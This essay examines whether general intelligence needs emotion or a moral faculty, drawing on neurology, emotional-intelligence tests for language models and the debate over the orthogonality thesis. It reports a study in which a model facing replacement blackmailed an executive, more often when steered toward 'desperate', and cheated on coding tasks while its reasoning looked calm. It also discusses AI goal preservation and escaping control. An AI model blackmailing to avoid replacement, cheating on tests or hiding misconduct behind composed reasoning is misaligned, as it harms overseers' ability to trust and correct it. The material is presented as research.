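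According to the psychologists Amit Goldenberg and James Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions about the threat, makes frightening details easier to remember and prepares a person to act. These changes happen together, last longer than a reflex and fade once the situation is over, whereas a scheduler that moves one task above another produces none of them.

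A limited agent may benefit from changing many settings at once. Gros points out that the brain's neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin, spread over large areas and alter how whole groups of neurons work. They can shift an animal from exploring, when it is curious and easily distracted, to concentrating on one task. An animal that spots a predator needs to stop exploring, stop digesting and start running, and it has no time to make each change separately.

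But a computer need not share the animal's limits. A system with several processors could watch for fires with one and keep writing the letter with another. Gros would reply that computing power is always scarce compared with the difficulty of the world's problems. That is probably right, but an agent can be short of computing power without relying on a single change of mood to control everything it does. Scarce computing power therefore makes priorities and interruptions almost unavoidable, but human-like emotions are one possible way to provide them.

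The argument also depends on the agent choosing its own goals. Gros accepts that a large collection of specialised programs, with another program selecting among them, would not do this, and that most commercial users wouldn't mind. A system could handle a very wide range of tasks that people gave it without choosing its own goals. But it would still need to set priorities within a long task, such as whether to fix a fault before finishing a report.

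### Patients who reason well and decide badly

Neurology seems to offer more direct evidence. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described an accountant, known as EVR, who had a brain tumour removed at 35. The operation also destroyed parts of both frontal lobes. Afterwards EVR still did very well on intelligence tests, but he could not keep a job, lost his savings in an unwise business partnership and divorced twice. He could spend hours comparing restaurants' menus and seating plans without managing to choose where to have dinner.

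Later patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, had similar problems. The review *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease* describes them as keeping average intelligence and memory but making everyday decisions that go against their long-term interests.

Damasio explained this with the somatic marker hypothesis. When an action turns out badly, the person's body reacts, for example with sweating or a tight stomach. The next time they consider a similar action, the brain revives some of that reaction, and the unease steers them away before they have compared all the options. On this account, the patients can still list the pros and cons of each restaurant, but no option feels better or worse than the others.

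Damasio's group designed the Iowa gambling task to test the idea. A player starts with $2,000 and draws 100 cards from four decks, trying to make as much money as possible. Every card pays something, but some also carry a loss. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* sets out the original payments, which work out like this for the first ten cards of each deck:

| Deck | Payment per card | Losses in ten cards | Net result |
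|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, of $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One, of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, of $50 each | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One, of $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players gradually moved from decks A and B to decks C and D, while the patients preferred A and B throughout. The experimenters also measured the electrical conductivity of the players' skin, which rises slightly with sweating. According to *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, the patients reacted to wins and losses after they happened, but did not develop the reaction beforehand that would have distinguished the good decks from the bad ones.

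The most influential version of the experiment, from 1997, compared ten healthy people with six patients. The researchers paused the game at intervals to find out what the players knew. They reported that healthy players began to choose well, and to sweat before drawing from a bad deck, before they could say which decks were bad. Some of the patients worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing from them.

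### The criticism of the gambling task

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, challenged the claim about healthy players. They suspected the players had known more than they reported, because the original questions were open-ended and rather vague. *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* describes their new questionnaire, in which players rated each deck, explained their ratings, and estimated the deck's average wins, losses and net result. Their answers showed that players who chose well usually knew which decks were better. They even reported the right strategy more reliably than they followed it.

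If healthy players know which decks are good, we don't need an unconscious bodily signal to explain why they choose them. But we can infer little about the patients from this. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that Maia and McClelland had repeated only part of the experiment, without patients or measurements of skin responses. They also argued that emotion might matter precisely when someone knows the right strategy but doesn't follow it.

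There are other explanations for the patients' choices, however. *Is knowing always feeling?* (Sanfey and Cohen, 2004), a commentary on the dispute, mentions that such patients seem to prefer riskier situations in general. The patients may also be unable to stop doing something that worked at first, which needn't involve a missing emotion. Deck B pays $100 eight times in a row before its first loss, so a player who can't break an early habit will keep returning to it.

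Later reviews have added to the doubts. Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence point out in *The somatic marker hypothesis* that the evidence comes largely from this one task, so any ambiguity in the task affects most of the support for the theory. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* lists further problems, including that the emotions might follow the choices rather than precede them, and that healthy players' strategies vary widely. It also gives the defenders' answer that these problems don't refute the hypothesis, that other kinds of data support it, and that Damasio never claimed that bodily signals replace reasoning.

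*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a 2025 review, is more critical and describes the evidence against an important role for the body in producing emotions as overwhelming. Even if that is correct, it counts against Damasio's mechanism more than against the importance of emotion, because the brain could attach values to options without signals from the body. This would be convenient for AI, since most AI systems don't have bodies.

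### What brain damage can show about other minds

The clinical evidence is good enough to show that people can keep most of the abilities that intelligence tests measure and still make disastrous decisions. It is less clear that the patients' problem was a lack of emotion. They still reacted to wins and losses, so they were not emotionless, and the damaged region does several jobs. (People with similar damage can also judge some moral questions unusually, which the next section considers.)

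If Damasio was right about the cause, human brains rely on emotion to make decisions, but it doesn't follow that every intelligent system must. A petrol engine stops if its spark plugs fail, while a diesel engine has no spark plugs and ignites its fuel by compressing it. We can still learn from the petrol engine's failure that a diesel engine needs some way to ignite its fuel. Similarly, EVR's difficulty choosing a restaurant suggests that any system that makes decisions needs some way to value its options and to stop comparing them. A program can stop comparing by following a simple rule, such as taking the best option it has found after five minutes.

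EVR could still talk, calculate and reason about a wide range of subjects, which also counts against the view that generality requires emotion. By the standards of breadth and strength used for AI, he looks like a general intelligence with one weakness, poor decision-making. That weakness is very damaging because bad decisions can spoil almost anything a person tries to do.

### Emotion as an extra, or a source of error

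Li and colleagues also collect the opposing arguments. AlphaGo, which has no emotional mechanism, beat the best human players. In one experiment with a robot that helped people with an assembly task, users found an expressive, apologetic version more personable than a neutral one but took significantly longer to finish the task with it. Some critics fear that a machine with negative emotions might attend to its own distress instead of its work, or become irrational in the ways people do.

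The first two examples are weaker than they seem. AlphaGo's designers gave it one goal, so it never faced the problem that emotions are supposed to solve. The robot's apologies were outward expressions, so the time it lost to them doesn't show whether an internal state that redirected its attention would have helped.

The worry about irrationality is more serious, because emotions can interrupt everything else, which is useful in a fire but harmful in an exam. Li and colleagues conclude that narrow tools don't need emotion, but that an autonomous, socially active AGI probably does, in a form that its operators can limit or switch off. By emotion they mean an internal drive and a system for evaluating outcomes, so their conclusion is close to the modest version of the resource argument.

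There is little direct evidence that emotional mechanisms improve performance. The survey reports one memory system that grouped what it had learned partly by emotional similarity. It reached 51.1% accuracy on one dataset and 89.3% on another, compared with 46.1% and 80.0% without the emotional part. But both datasets were of people expressing emotions, so information about emotion was almost certain to help. A similar gain on tasks such as planning a journey or proving a theorem would be much better evidence.

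Emotion may also depend on intelligence more than the reverse. Bartneck and colleagues examined a standard model for giving emotions to artificial characters, which has 22 categories such as pity, relief and gratitude. To react sensibly when a user hands it bananas, a character has to know whether it likes them, whether the user is a friend, whether the user will miss them and how often this happens. Designers can list all of that for a small virtual world but not for somebody's home. So a machine without broad knowledge could have only crude emotions, and it might not have richer ones until it was already fairly general.

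### Language models on emotional intelligence tests

Until recently, it was reasonable to suspect that a machine without feelings would be bad at understanding them. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five tests designed for people to six language models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker has to decide whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. (The answer is relief.)

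| Test | Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | Choose the most effective action for someone in a bad situation | 52% | 78% |
| STEU | Work out what someone feels, or what caused it | 60% | 78% |
| GEMOK-Blends | Name the two emotions in a longer story | 67% | 85% |
| GECo Regulation | Choose helpful thoughts after a setback at work | 56% | 86% |
| GECo Management | Decide how to deal with someone else's emotion at work | 45% | 75% |

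On average, the models scored 81% and people 56%. The human figures came from the studies that first validated the tests, mostly with students, so the comparison might have favored the models. But when Schlegel and colleagues later gave the original tests or shortened versions to adults in Britain and the United States, the averages were still between 54% and 69%.

A better objection is that the models may have seen the answers, since the questions for at least three of the tests were available online. The second half of the study partly answers this objection, because writing a usable test takes more than remembering an old one. ChatGPT-4 wrote new versions of all five tests, and 467 people took both the old and the new ones. The new questions were not paraphrases of the old, and their overall difficulty was nearly the same, with average scores of 63% and 62%. Individual tests matched less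 closely. People scored 93% on ChatGPT-4's version of the STEM and 69% on the original, so some of its questions were far too easy.

These results are about recognising emotions and knowing how to handle them. In the regulation test, for example, the test-taker imagines being criticised by a boss after finishing an important project, and earns marks for remembering the client's praise rather than deciding that the boss is always unfair. A model can choose the right thoughts without having been upset. Schlegel and colleagues likewise say that their findings don't address whether AI can feel with someone. They also warn that real conversations are more ambiguous than short scenarios with multiple-choice answers, and that all five tests came from Western countries.

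Schlegel and colleagues cite a study in which an earlier version of ChatGPT answered patients' questions from an online forum. Its answers received higher ratings for empathy than those of human doctors, who may have felt more empathy than they expressed.

### Emotion concepts inside Claude

Test scores can't show whether a model has functional emotions, because those are internal states. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic looked for them inside one of the company's models, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started with 171 words for emotions, such as "calm" and "desperate". For each word, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that way, without using the word. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories, averaged it for each emotion, and subtracted the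 average across all the emotions. This gave them an "emotion vector" for each emotion, a pattern of activity associated with that emotion in particular.

The vectors respond to meaning as well as vocabulary. In one test, a user reported taking Tylenol and feeling great. When the researchers raised the dose in the message from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, which is dangerous, the "terrified" vector became more active, although nothing in the message sounded frightened.

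The vectors also affect what the model does. The researchers could artificially strengthen or weaken a vector, which is called steering. They first had the model choose between pairs of activities, then used its choices to rate each activity the way chess players are rated. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average. With that increase, an activity that had been chosen half the time over an equally rated one would be chosen about 77% of the time.

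Steering had more worrying effects in a fictional office scenario, where the model learned that another system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Increasing the "desperate" vector raised this rate to 72%, and increasing the "calm" vector reduced it to zero. On programming problems that had no honest solution, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% with the "desperate" vector strongly suppressed to about 70% with it strongly increased. The model sometimes cheated while its written reasoning stayed composed, so a functional emotion can affect behavior without showing in the text.

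Sofroniew and colleagues call these states functional emotions and don't claim that the model feels anything. They also found important differences from human emotions. The same vectors become active for the emotions of the user, Claude and characters in a story. They mostly represent whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words, whereas a person who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The researchers looked for a lasting emotional state but didn't find a convincing one. They suggest that the model may not need one, because it can look back at the earlier conversation whenever the emotion becomes relevant again.

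Goldenberg and Gross think even "functional emotions" is too strong a term. They accept that Claude interprets situations somewhat as people do, but they object on two grounds. First, brain-imaging studies haven't found a consistent pattern for each human emotion. Fear of a dog and fear of an exam can look quite different in the brain, so a single, reliable vector for fear looks to them more like knowledge of the concept than like the emotion. Second, they argue that the vectors change the model's output without reorganising how it works. They see no sign that the vectors narrow its attention, speed up its decisions or have a lasting effect on its motivation.

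The objection that these states are too consistent to be emotions is not decisive. The method averages the model's activity over 1,200 stories, so it would produce one vector per emotion even if that activity varied a lot from story to story. Regularity also seems like an odd reason to deny that a state is fear.

The second objection is stronger, because the experiments measured choices and text more than changes in processing. But Goldenberg and Gross go too far when they infer from the model's fixed structure that no such changes occur. A model's current internal activity affects which earlier words it attends to, and a model that reasons in writing can vary how long it reasons before it acts. Researchers could check whether the "desperate" vector makes Claude attend mainly to the threat or consider fewer options. Goldenberg and Gross say they would accept evidence of that kind, and that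 an AI would not need a body, a face or conscious feelings to qualify.

The presence of emotion concepts in Claude doesn't show that its broad abilities depend on them. Claude learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and representing desperation helps it predict what a desperate character will do next, so it is not surprising that it has such concepts. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?* suggests that they help Claude solve complex problems. That may be so, but in these experiments extra desperation mainly produced cheating. A direct test would suppress all the emotion vectors together and measure how well the model could still do mathematics, planning and programming.

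### Tasks that involve other people's feelings

Whether a system without emotions could be fully general depends partly on which tasks "general" covers. If it leaves out tasks that involve other people's feelings, a machine that doesn't understand emotions can qualify, but the definition then omits much of what people do all day, including most of parenting, management and friendship. If those tasks count, a machine that can't comfort a mourner or calm an angry customer is less general than a person who can.

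Including tasks such as comforting a mourner in general intelligence still doesn't make feeling a requirement. The system has to work out what the person has lost, judge whether they want advice or company, and find words that help. It may also need to keep the conversation in mind and treat it as more urgent than its other work. This involves recognizing and expressing emotion and, at least in the modest sense, having functional emotion. Language models already do some of these things well, and nobody has shown that the models feel anything.

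A test could include a task that only a feeling system could perform, such as sharing a friend's grief, where sharing means actually feeling some of it. A system without feelings would fail by definition, but an examiner would have to give it the same score as a system that felt grief and did and said exactly the same things. The mourner might care a great deal about which of the two was present, and that would be a good reason to want a friend there, even if the unfeeling system could learn every task that the friend could.

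## Whether general intelligence requires a moral faculty

Whether general intelligence requires a moral faculty depends on what "moral faculty" means, because people use the phrase for several different abilities. If a shop assistant finds a customer's wallet, knowing that it would be wrong to keep the money and being able to explain why is moral understanding. Being moved by that thought to return the wallet is moral motivation, which a machine might lack even if it comforts mourners well. If the assistant later decides that getting rich, until then their main aim in life, isn't worth pursuing, they are revising a final goal, which is a goal pursued for its own sake rather than as a step towards something else.

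A system that could do everything an adult can learn to do would need considerable moral understanding. Judges, head teachers and nurses face moral questions every week, and a system that couldn't tell a fair punishment from an unfair one would make a bad judge or head teacher. It is much less obvious that the system would have to care about fairness. If it worked out the fair punishment and imposed it only because its makers rewarded it, it would pass the same tests as a system that cared. Most of the dispute is about whether a sufficiently intelligent system would come to care anyway.

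### The orthogonality thesis

The best-known denial that general intelligence requires a moral faculty is the orthogonality thesis, from *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). According to this thesis, "more or less any level of intelligence" can in principle occur together with "more or less any final goal". A brilliant AI might want only to count the grains of sand on a beach, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

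The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a system that had an urgent goal of becoming stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a forum post, warns that people who worry about AI tend to slide from saying an intelligent AI could have terrible goals to saying it probably would. Bostrom also notes that the thesis doesn't imply it would be easy to give a superintelligence whatever goal we liked. So even if the thesis is true, nearly all the AI systems people build might turn out kind, or nearly all dangerous.

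Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This is instrumental intelligence, which a burglar can have as much of as a locksmith. Legg and Hutter's measure is also instrumental, since it takes the agent's rewards as given. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) likewise treats AGI as a claim about what a system can do, whatever its goals, and calls the separate ability to question whether a goal is worth pursuing "wisdom".

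If intelligence is defined as skill at reaching goals, the thesis is easy to accept, because that skill doesn't determine which goals a system has. It is harder to say whether a system could have general intelligence if it were intelligent only in this sense.

### Müller and Cannon's argument

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that a general intelligence would have to be more than instrumental. They begin with the standard argument that AI might destroy humanity:

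1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can accompany any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity's existence.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The claim about control relies on general intelligence, because people imagine a superintelligence as a mind like ours with much more ability. Minds like ours can reflect on their goals. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could wonder whether this was a good way to spend a life, and stop. The claim about goals relies on instrumental intelligence, which doesn't include the ability to reflect on goals. If the word changes its meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

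They then try to repair the argument by using one meaning throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis has to hold for agents that can think about their goals as well as we can. Müller and Cannon see four ways to defend that:

- Intelligent agents can't really reflect on their goals.
- They can, but they wouldn't.
- They would reflect, but would never revise their goals as a result.
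- They would revise their goals, but wouldn't act on the new ones.

They reject all four because people do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the claim about control becomes doubtful. AlphaGo finds superb moves but can't do any harm, because it can't consider anything outside the game. To become dangerous, a Go program would have to realise, for instance, that it can't win if somebody switches it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow an order, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. People who fear a vastly improved AlphaGo expect it to consider bribing its opponent or killing everyone, but not to consider whether some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon see no good reason why it would consider the former but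 not the latter.

The comparison with the general is weaker than it looks, though. A general who gives up a battle to win the war is still looking for means to an end, only a larger one. A better example would be a general who decided that the war was unjust. A Go program has a reason to think about bribery and power switches, since both affect whether it wins, but it has no similar reason to ask whether winning matters. The line between the two kinds of thought therefore isn't arbitrary.

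If Müller and Cannon are right, their argument applies to weak general minds as well as superintelligent ones. Their evidence is that ordinary people can question their own goals, and even a child can decide that keeping a friend matters more than winning every game. On their view, a machine that could never question its goals would lack general intelligence, however many subjects it mastered.

### How an agent would judge a new goal

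The mathematician Häggström (2021) considers the four defences one at a time in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. A superintelligence could certainly reflect on its final goals, because it has to outperform us in virtually every field, including ethics. It would probably do so sometimes, though how often may depend on its design. It would also act on whatever goals it had, since an AI's goals are by definition what it acts to achieve. But Häggström thinks it would rarely or never revise its final goals, except in some unusual situations.

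Suppose an AI's only final goal is to make paperclips, and somebody suggests that it should preserve ecosystems instead. To decide which goal is better, it needs a standard of comparison. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so its standard is still the number of paperclips. It might expect results like these:

| Choice | Paperclips made | Lakes preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the paperclip goal | 1 trillion | 0 |
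| Switch to preserving ecosystems | 1,000 | 5,000 |

If *P* is the number of paperclips and E is the number the AI expects after each choice, it keeps its goal whenever

E(*P* | keep) > E(*P* | switch)

The lakes don't appear in this comparison, so the AI would still choose the top row even if it knew more ecology than anyone alive and understood exactly why people love lakes. Bostrom calls this tendency goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later. Most parents would likewise refuse a pill that made them stop caring about their children, even if it guaranteed they would never regret taking it.

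In Häggström's example of an exception, a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maker and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the paperclip maker refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor can find. If the paperclip maker obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. Obeying produces more paperclips, so the paperclip maker rewrites its goal. Bostrom describes a milder case, in which an agent makes honouring its commitments a final goal so that others will trust it in a deal. In both cases the agent adopts the new goal because doing so serves the old one, and moral insight plays no part.

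Häggström also replies, about the improved AlphaGo, that being able to consider a claim is different from concluding that it is true. The program could consider whether killing everyone is bad. If "bad" means breaking the Ten Commandments, or reducing the world's total pleasure, it could correctly conclude that killing everyone is bad and still do it, because its only goal is to win at Go. If "bad" means bad for that goal, then killing everyone isn't bad unless it makes the program lose games. A more intelligent program would be less likely to mistakenly conclude that it is bad in this sense, just as it would be less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese.

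This is a good reply to Müller and Cannon, but it works best for an agent with a clear and fixed final goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent AI couldn't see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. Häggström answered that an AI that switched for this reason had never had the goal of maximising paperclips. Its real goal had been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. On that reading, no agent can reason its way out of a final goal, because any apparent case shows that the goal wasn't final. Häggström concedes that the answer is somewhat circular, since it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of what the critics doubt.

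Human goals are not obviously fixed in this way. Häggström suggests that we change them so readily because we don't clearly know what they are, and this may be true of some AI systems too. An agent with vague or conflicting goals could well revise them after reflection. But nothing in Müller and Cannon's argument guarantees that the new goals would be better, and reflection can make goals worse, as when a generous student concludes after years of thought that only money matters.

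For the orthogonality thesis to be true, only one agent like the paperclip maximizer has to be possible at each level of intelligence. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, argues that superintelligent agents could have almost any goal, and gives Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, as a theoretical example. Müller and Cannon point out that AIXI can't revise the rewards it pursues, so they would classify its intelligence as merely instrumental. Yet AIXI has the highest possible score for universal intelligence, which measures performance across all computable environments. If generality means breadth of achievement, then an agent can be as general as is mathematically possible without being able to question its goals, although AIXI itself can't be built.

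### Goals that an AI has to learn

The paperclip maker's goal was suspiciously simple. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, asks whether staples would count as paperclips, and whether a clip 20 nanometres long would count, although it couldn't hold any paper. Programmers can't settle every such question in advance, so Petersen expects a superintelligence to have to work out for itself what its final goal is. The argument goes on from there roughly as follows:

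1. An AI can't learn a final goal by checking it against a deeper goal, because the deeper goal would then be the final one.
2. It can instead look for coherence, adjusting its aims and its beliefs until they fit together.
3. Its aims have to fit those of its future versions and copies. Software can split and merge so easily that there is no sharp line between these copies and other agents.
4. The same reasoning extends backwards to its designers, whose purposes explain why it makes paperclips at all. They wanted useful ones.
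5. There is no sharp line between its designers and everybody else either, so the AI ends up looking for coherence among everyone's goals, which is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

The argument is weakest where it moves from the AI to its designers. People know that sexual desire exists because it led their ancestors to have children, and they still use contraception. Understanding the purpose behind a desire doesn't make anyone adopt that purpose. Coherence alone doesn't lead to kindness either. Petersen mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection that a perfectly coherent Caligula could aim to cause as much suffering as possible.

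Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30%, because the argument for this needs all of its claims to be true. Five independent claims, each 80% likely, have about a 33% chance of all being true. The argument also doesn't apply to an AI whose goal is simple enough to specify completely, such as making paperclips of one exact alloy, shape and size.

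### Whether moral truths would motivate an AI

Petersen tries to get from intelligence to ethics without assuming that there are moral truths. The more traditional route assumes that there are, and Häggström accepts that it could defeat the paperclip argument. It requires three things to be true:

- There are objective moral truths, a view known as moral realism.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them.
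- Any such agent that knows them will act on them. This is a strong form of a view called moral internalism.

Häggström uses the name "Moral Realism Tall Order" for the combined claim that moral truths exist, that reason can find them, and that they would motivate a superintelligence that found them. He doubts this but doesn't rule it out. If there are no moral truths, or reason can't find them, a superintelligence won't discover any. If it discovers them but they don't motivate it, it may know that killing is wrong without being moved to avoid killing, just as a contented smoker may know the risk of lung cancer and keep smoking.

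*Against Coercion* (2026) offers a more optimistic argument. If moral truths are as real as mathematical ones, humans and AI have a decent chance of agreeing about values, and a genuinely moral AI would follow the true values whatever its designers wanted. But the paper also stresses that agents can break moral laws, unlike physical ones, and that we can blame people only because of this. An agent that can break a moral law can presumably do so knowingly, so discovering the law doesn't guarantee good conduct.

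Philosophers are divided on these questions. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, reports a 2020 survey in which 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. The true figure is probably lower because realists are, in Dung's view, more likely than other philosophers to reject internalism.

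Dung also argues that even if internalism were true, it wouldn't make a superintelligence safe. Strong internalists don't usually deny that a professor could write excellent papers on ethics and give wise advice while feeling no inclination to follow any of it. They would say that the professor doesn't sincerely judge "I ought to do this", because in their view a sincere moral judgement always motivates. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence could still call killing wrong and then kill everyone, though it wouldn't have made a genuine moral judgement.

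This works well against internalism as a view about what counts as a moral judgement. A realist could make a stronger claim, that nobody fully understands why cruelty is wrong without caring about it at least a little. An AI that didn't care at all would then lack some knowledge. Bostrom's answer is that an agent could have perfect instrumental rationality and still lack the faculty for fully grasping moral facts. That protects the orthogonality thesis, but an AI with this gap might not be better than us at ethics, and so might not excel in every domain that a superintelligence is supposed to cover. The problem is smaller for AGI, because if the AI answers moral questions as well as a thoughtful person, no test of its range will detect the missing knowledge.

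Some people defend the orthogonality thesis by denying that any goal is better than any other. Müller and Cannon object that anyone who takes this view can call human extinction a "risk" only by their own ethical standards, and can't discuss those standards with anyone who disagrees. Häggström calls this a straw man, because he is very sceptical about moral realism and still argues about ethics almost every day.

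Even if moral truths did motivate an AI, it might still destroy us. If the right thing to do were always to create as much pleasure as possible, a perfectly moral superintelligence might convert all the matter it could reach, including us, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom has suggested a compromise in which it would leave us the Milky Way and convert the rest.

Several sets of goals may also survive reflection, as Armstrong pointed out to Häggström. An AI's final goals would then depend on its initial ones. More intelligence would rule out some goals without leading every AI to the same ones, and designers' choices would still matter a great deal.

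### Whether learning brings values with it

Some critics of the orthogonality thesis base their arguments on how minds develop rather than on moral truth. According to Dung, the philosopher Peter Railton suspects that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations depend on each other. If so, removing an AI's moral sensitivity would damage the rest of its intelligence. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive and flourish, so intelligence always comes with values. *The Superwisdom Thesis*, a forum essay, goes further and defines intelligence as including the ability to tell what is valuable from what is worthless.

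These writers are right that an intelligent agent needs some values, because it would have no reason to act if it didn't prefer some results to others. But a chess engine also distinguishes good moves from bad ones, and a "good" move is only one that helps it win. Killer whales have evolved considerable intelligence along with a habit of tossing live seals around. *emergent morality in ai weakens the orthogonality thesis*, another forum post, makes a similar concession. An agent has to rank the steps towards its goal by value, but the goal itself can stay fixed.

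Dung's evidence on the other side comes from reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system to collect as much of some reward as possible. They can choose almost any reward, and the system may become extremely good at getting it. In one video game, a system became skilled at pursuing an aim that made little sense, going round in circles to collect points instead of playing as its designers intended.

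But a video game is a narrow task, and Dung leaves open whether a system could learn a wide range of real tasks from almost any reward, which matters a great deal for AGI. A system that practised negotiating with people who remembered being cheated would probably learn to be honest. But it might learn honesty only as a tactic, and cheat when nobody could find out.

The critics seem to have some historical support. Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the twentieth century's great scientists and other intellectuals supported Nazi Germany. The exceptions included the Nobel Prize-winning physicists Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark. Even without these exceptions, the pattern would be weak evidence about AI, because scientists share human instincts and had parents, teachers and friends who taught them to use those instincts well. Evidence about people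 whose concern for others is unusually weak would be more useful.

### What psychopathy shows

Psychopathy is a group of traits that includes a lack of empathy and guilt, dishonesty, superficial charm and poor impulse control. If intelligence and morality were closely connected, people with more of these traits should be noticeably less intelligent, or noticeably worse at telling right from wrong. Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many earlier studies, found these correlations with psychopathy:

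| Measure | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Intelligence | −0.07 |
| Unusual moral judgement, all tests | 0.14 |
| Unusual choices in dilemmas about sacrificing someone | 0.16 |
| Less advanced moral reasoning | 0.10 |
| Concern about harm | −0.26 |
| Concern about fairness | −0.17 |

The correlation of −0.07 between psychopathy and intelligence comes from *Untangling Intelligence, Psychopathy, Antisocial Personality Disorder, and Conduct Problems* (Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues, 2019). It means that differences in psychopathy account for about half a percent of the differences in intelligence. Interpersonal traits, such as charm and manipulation, went with slightly higher intelligence, while a lack of feeling went with slightly lower intelligence. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, which drew on 143 studies, also found no meaningful relationship between intelligence and psychopathy,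 narcissism or Machiavellianism, apart from a small negative link with the impulsive, antisocial side of psychopathy.

The other figures come from *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016), whose main analysis combined 23 studies of 4,376 people. In one of the dilemmas, a runaway train will kill five people unless someone pushes a heavy man off a bridge into its path. People with more psychopathic traits were slightly more willing to sacrifice one person in such cases. People with the brain damage that Damasio studied also tend to be more willing. But some moral philosophers defend sacrificing one to save five, so this answer isn't clearly a failure to understand morality.

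The reasoning tests are more informative, because they score people's reasons rather than their choices. In one, a man has to decide whether to steal a drug that could save his dying wife. Appeals to self-interest count as less advanced than appeals to general principles such as human rights. Psychopathy had a correlation of only 0.10 with less advanced reasoning, which was not statistically significant. The overall correlation of 0.14 may be too high, because the unpublished studies averaged 0.03.

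One explanation, which Marshall and colleagues consider the simplest, is that psychopathic people understand morality but don't care enough to act on it. The figures for harm and fairness fit this explanation fairly well. In a smaller analysis of questionnaires on what people consider relevant to right and wrong, people with more psychopathic traits gave both less weight. The questionnaires didn't measure behavior, and Marshall and colleagues are careful not to call the lower weight a lack of understanding.

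Most of the samples were students or members of the public, so they included few extreme cases of psychopathy, although the results for offenders were not significantly different. Giving the expected answer to a hypothetical dilemma is also easier than recognising cruelty in one's own marriage. Even so, these findings make a close connection between general intelligence and moral motivation hard to believe, at least in humans. People with very little concern for others can learn languages, run companies and pass law exams. These cases don't show that a mind could have no moral motivation at all, because psychopathy is a matter of degree.

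### Moral judgement and conduct in language models

Researchers can ask a language model moral questions and observe how it acts while completing a task. Models do well on the questions. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that they consistently show a high degree of moral understanding, and so are less likely to exploit a badly worded instruction as the paperclip maker would. It relies mainly on work from 2022 and 2023, which studied much weaker models than today's.

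More recent work supports the claim. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, cite a 2025 study by Zaim bin Ahmad and Takemoto and a 2026 study by Takemoto as evidence that, among the models companies have released, more capable ones tend to agree better with human moral intuitions. Such agreement is a limited measure of understanding, because a model could agree with us just by predicting what most people would say, and the majority is sometimes wrong.

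Myers and Everett attribute the agreement largely to the effort that companies put into safety training, rather than to capability itself. They say that the judgments of capable models without this training, or with its effects removed, don't match ours in the same way. If they are right, the trend in released models is poor evidence that intelligence leads to morality. But a model without safety training may still have learned what people consider wrong, even if that knowledge doesn't guide its answers.

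In nine studies with 3,895 participants, Myers and Everett found that people tended to assume a more intelligent AI would be better at moral judgement and more motivated to act morally. In two of the studies, participants rated an AI that was about as capable as current models, then rated it again after reading that a breakthrough had rapidly increased its intelligence. They rated the improved AI as more moral, although they had learned nothing new about its goals. They also considered it more dangerous.

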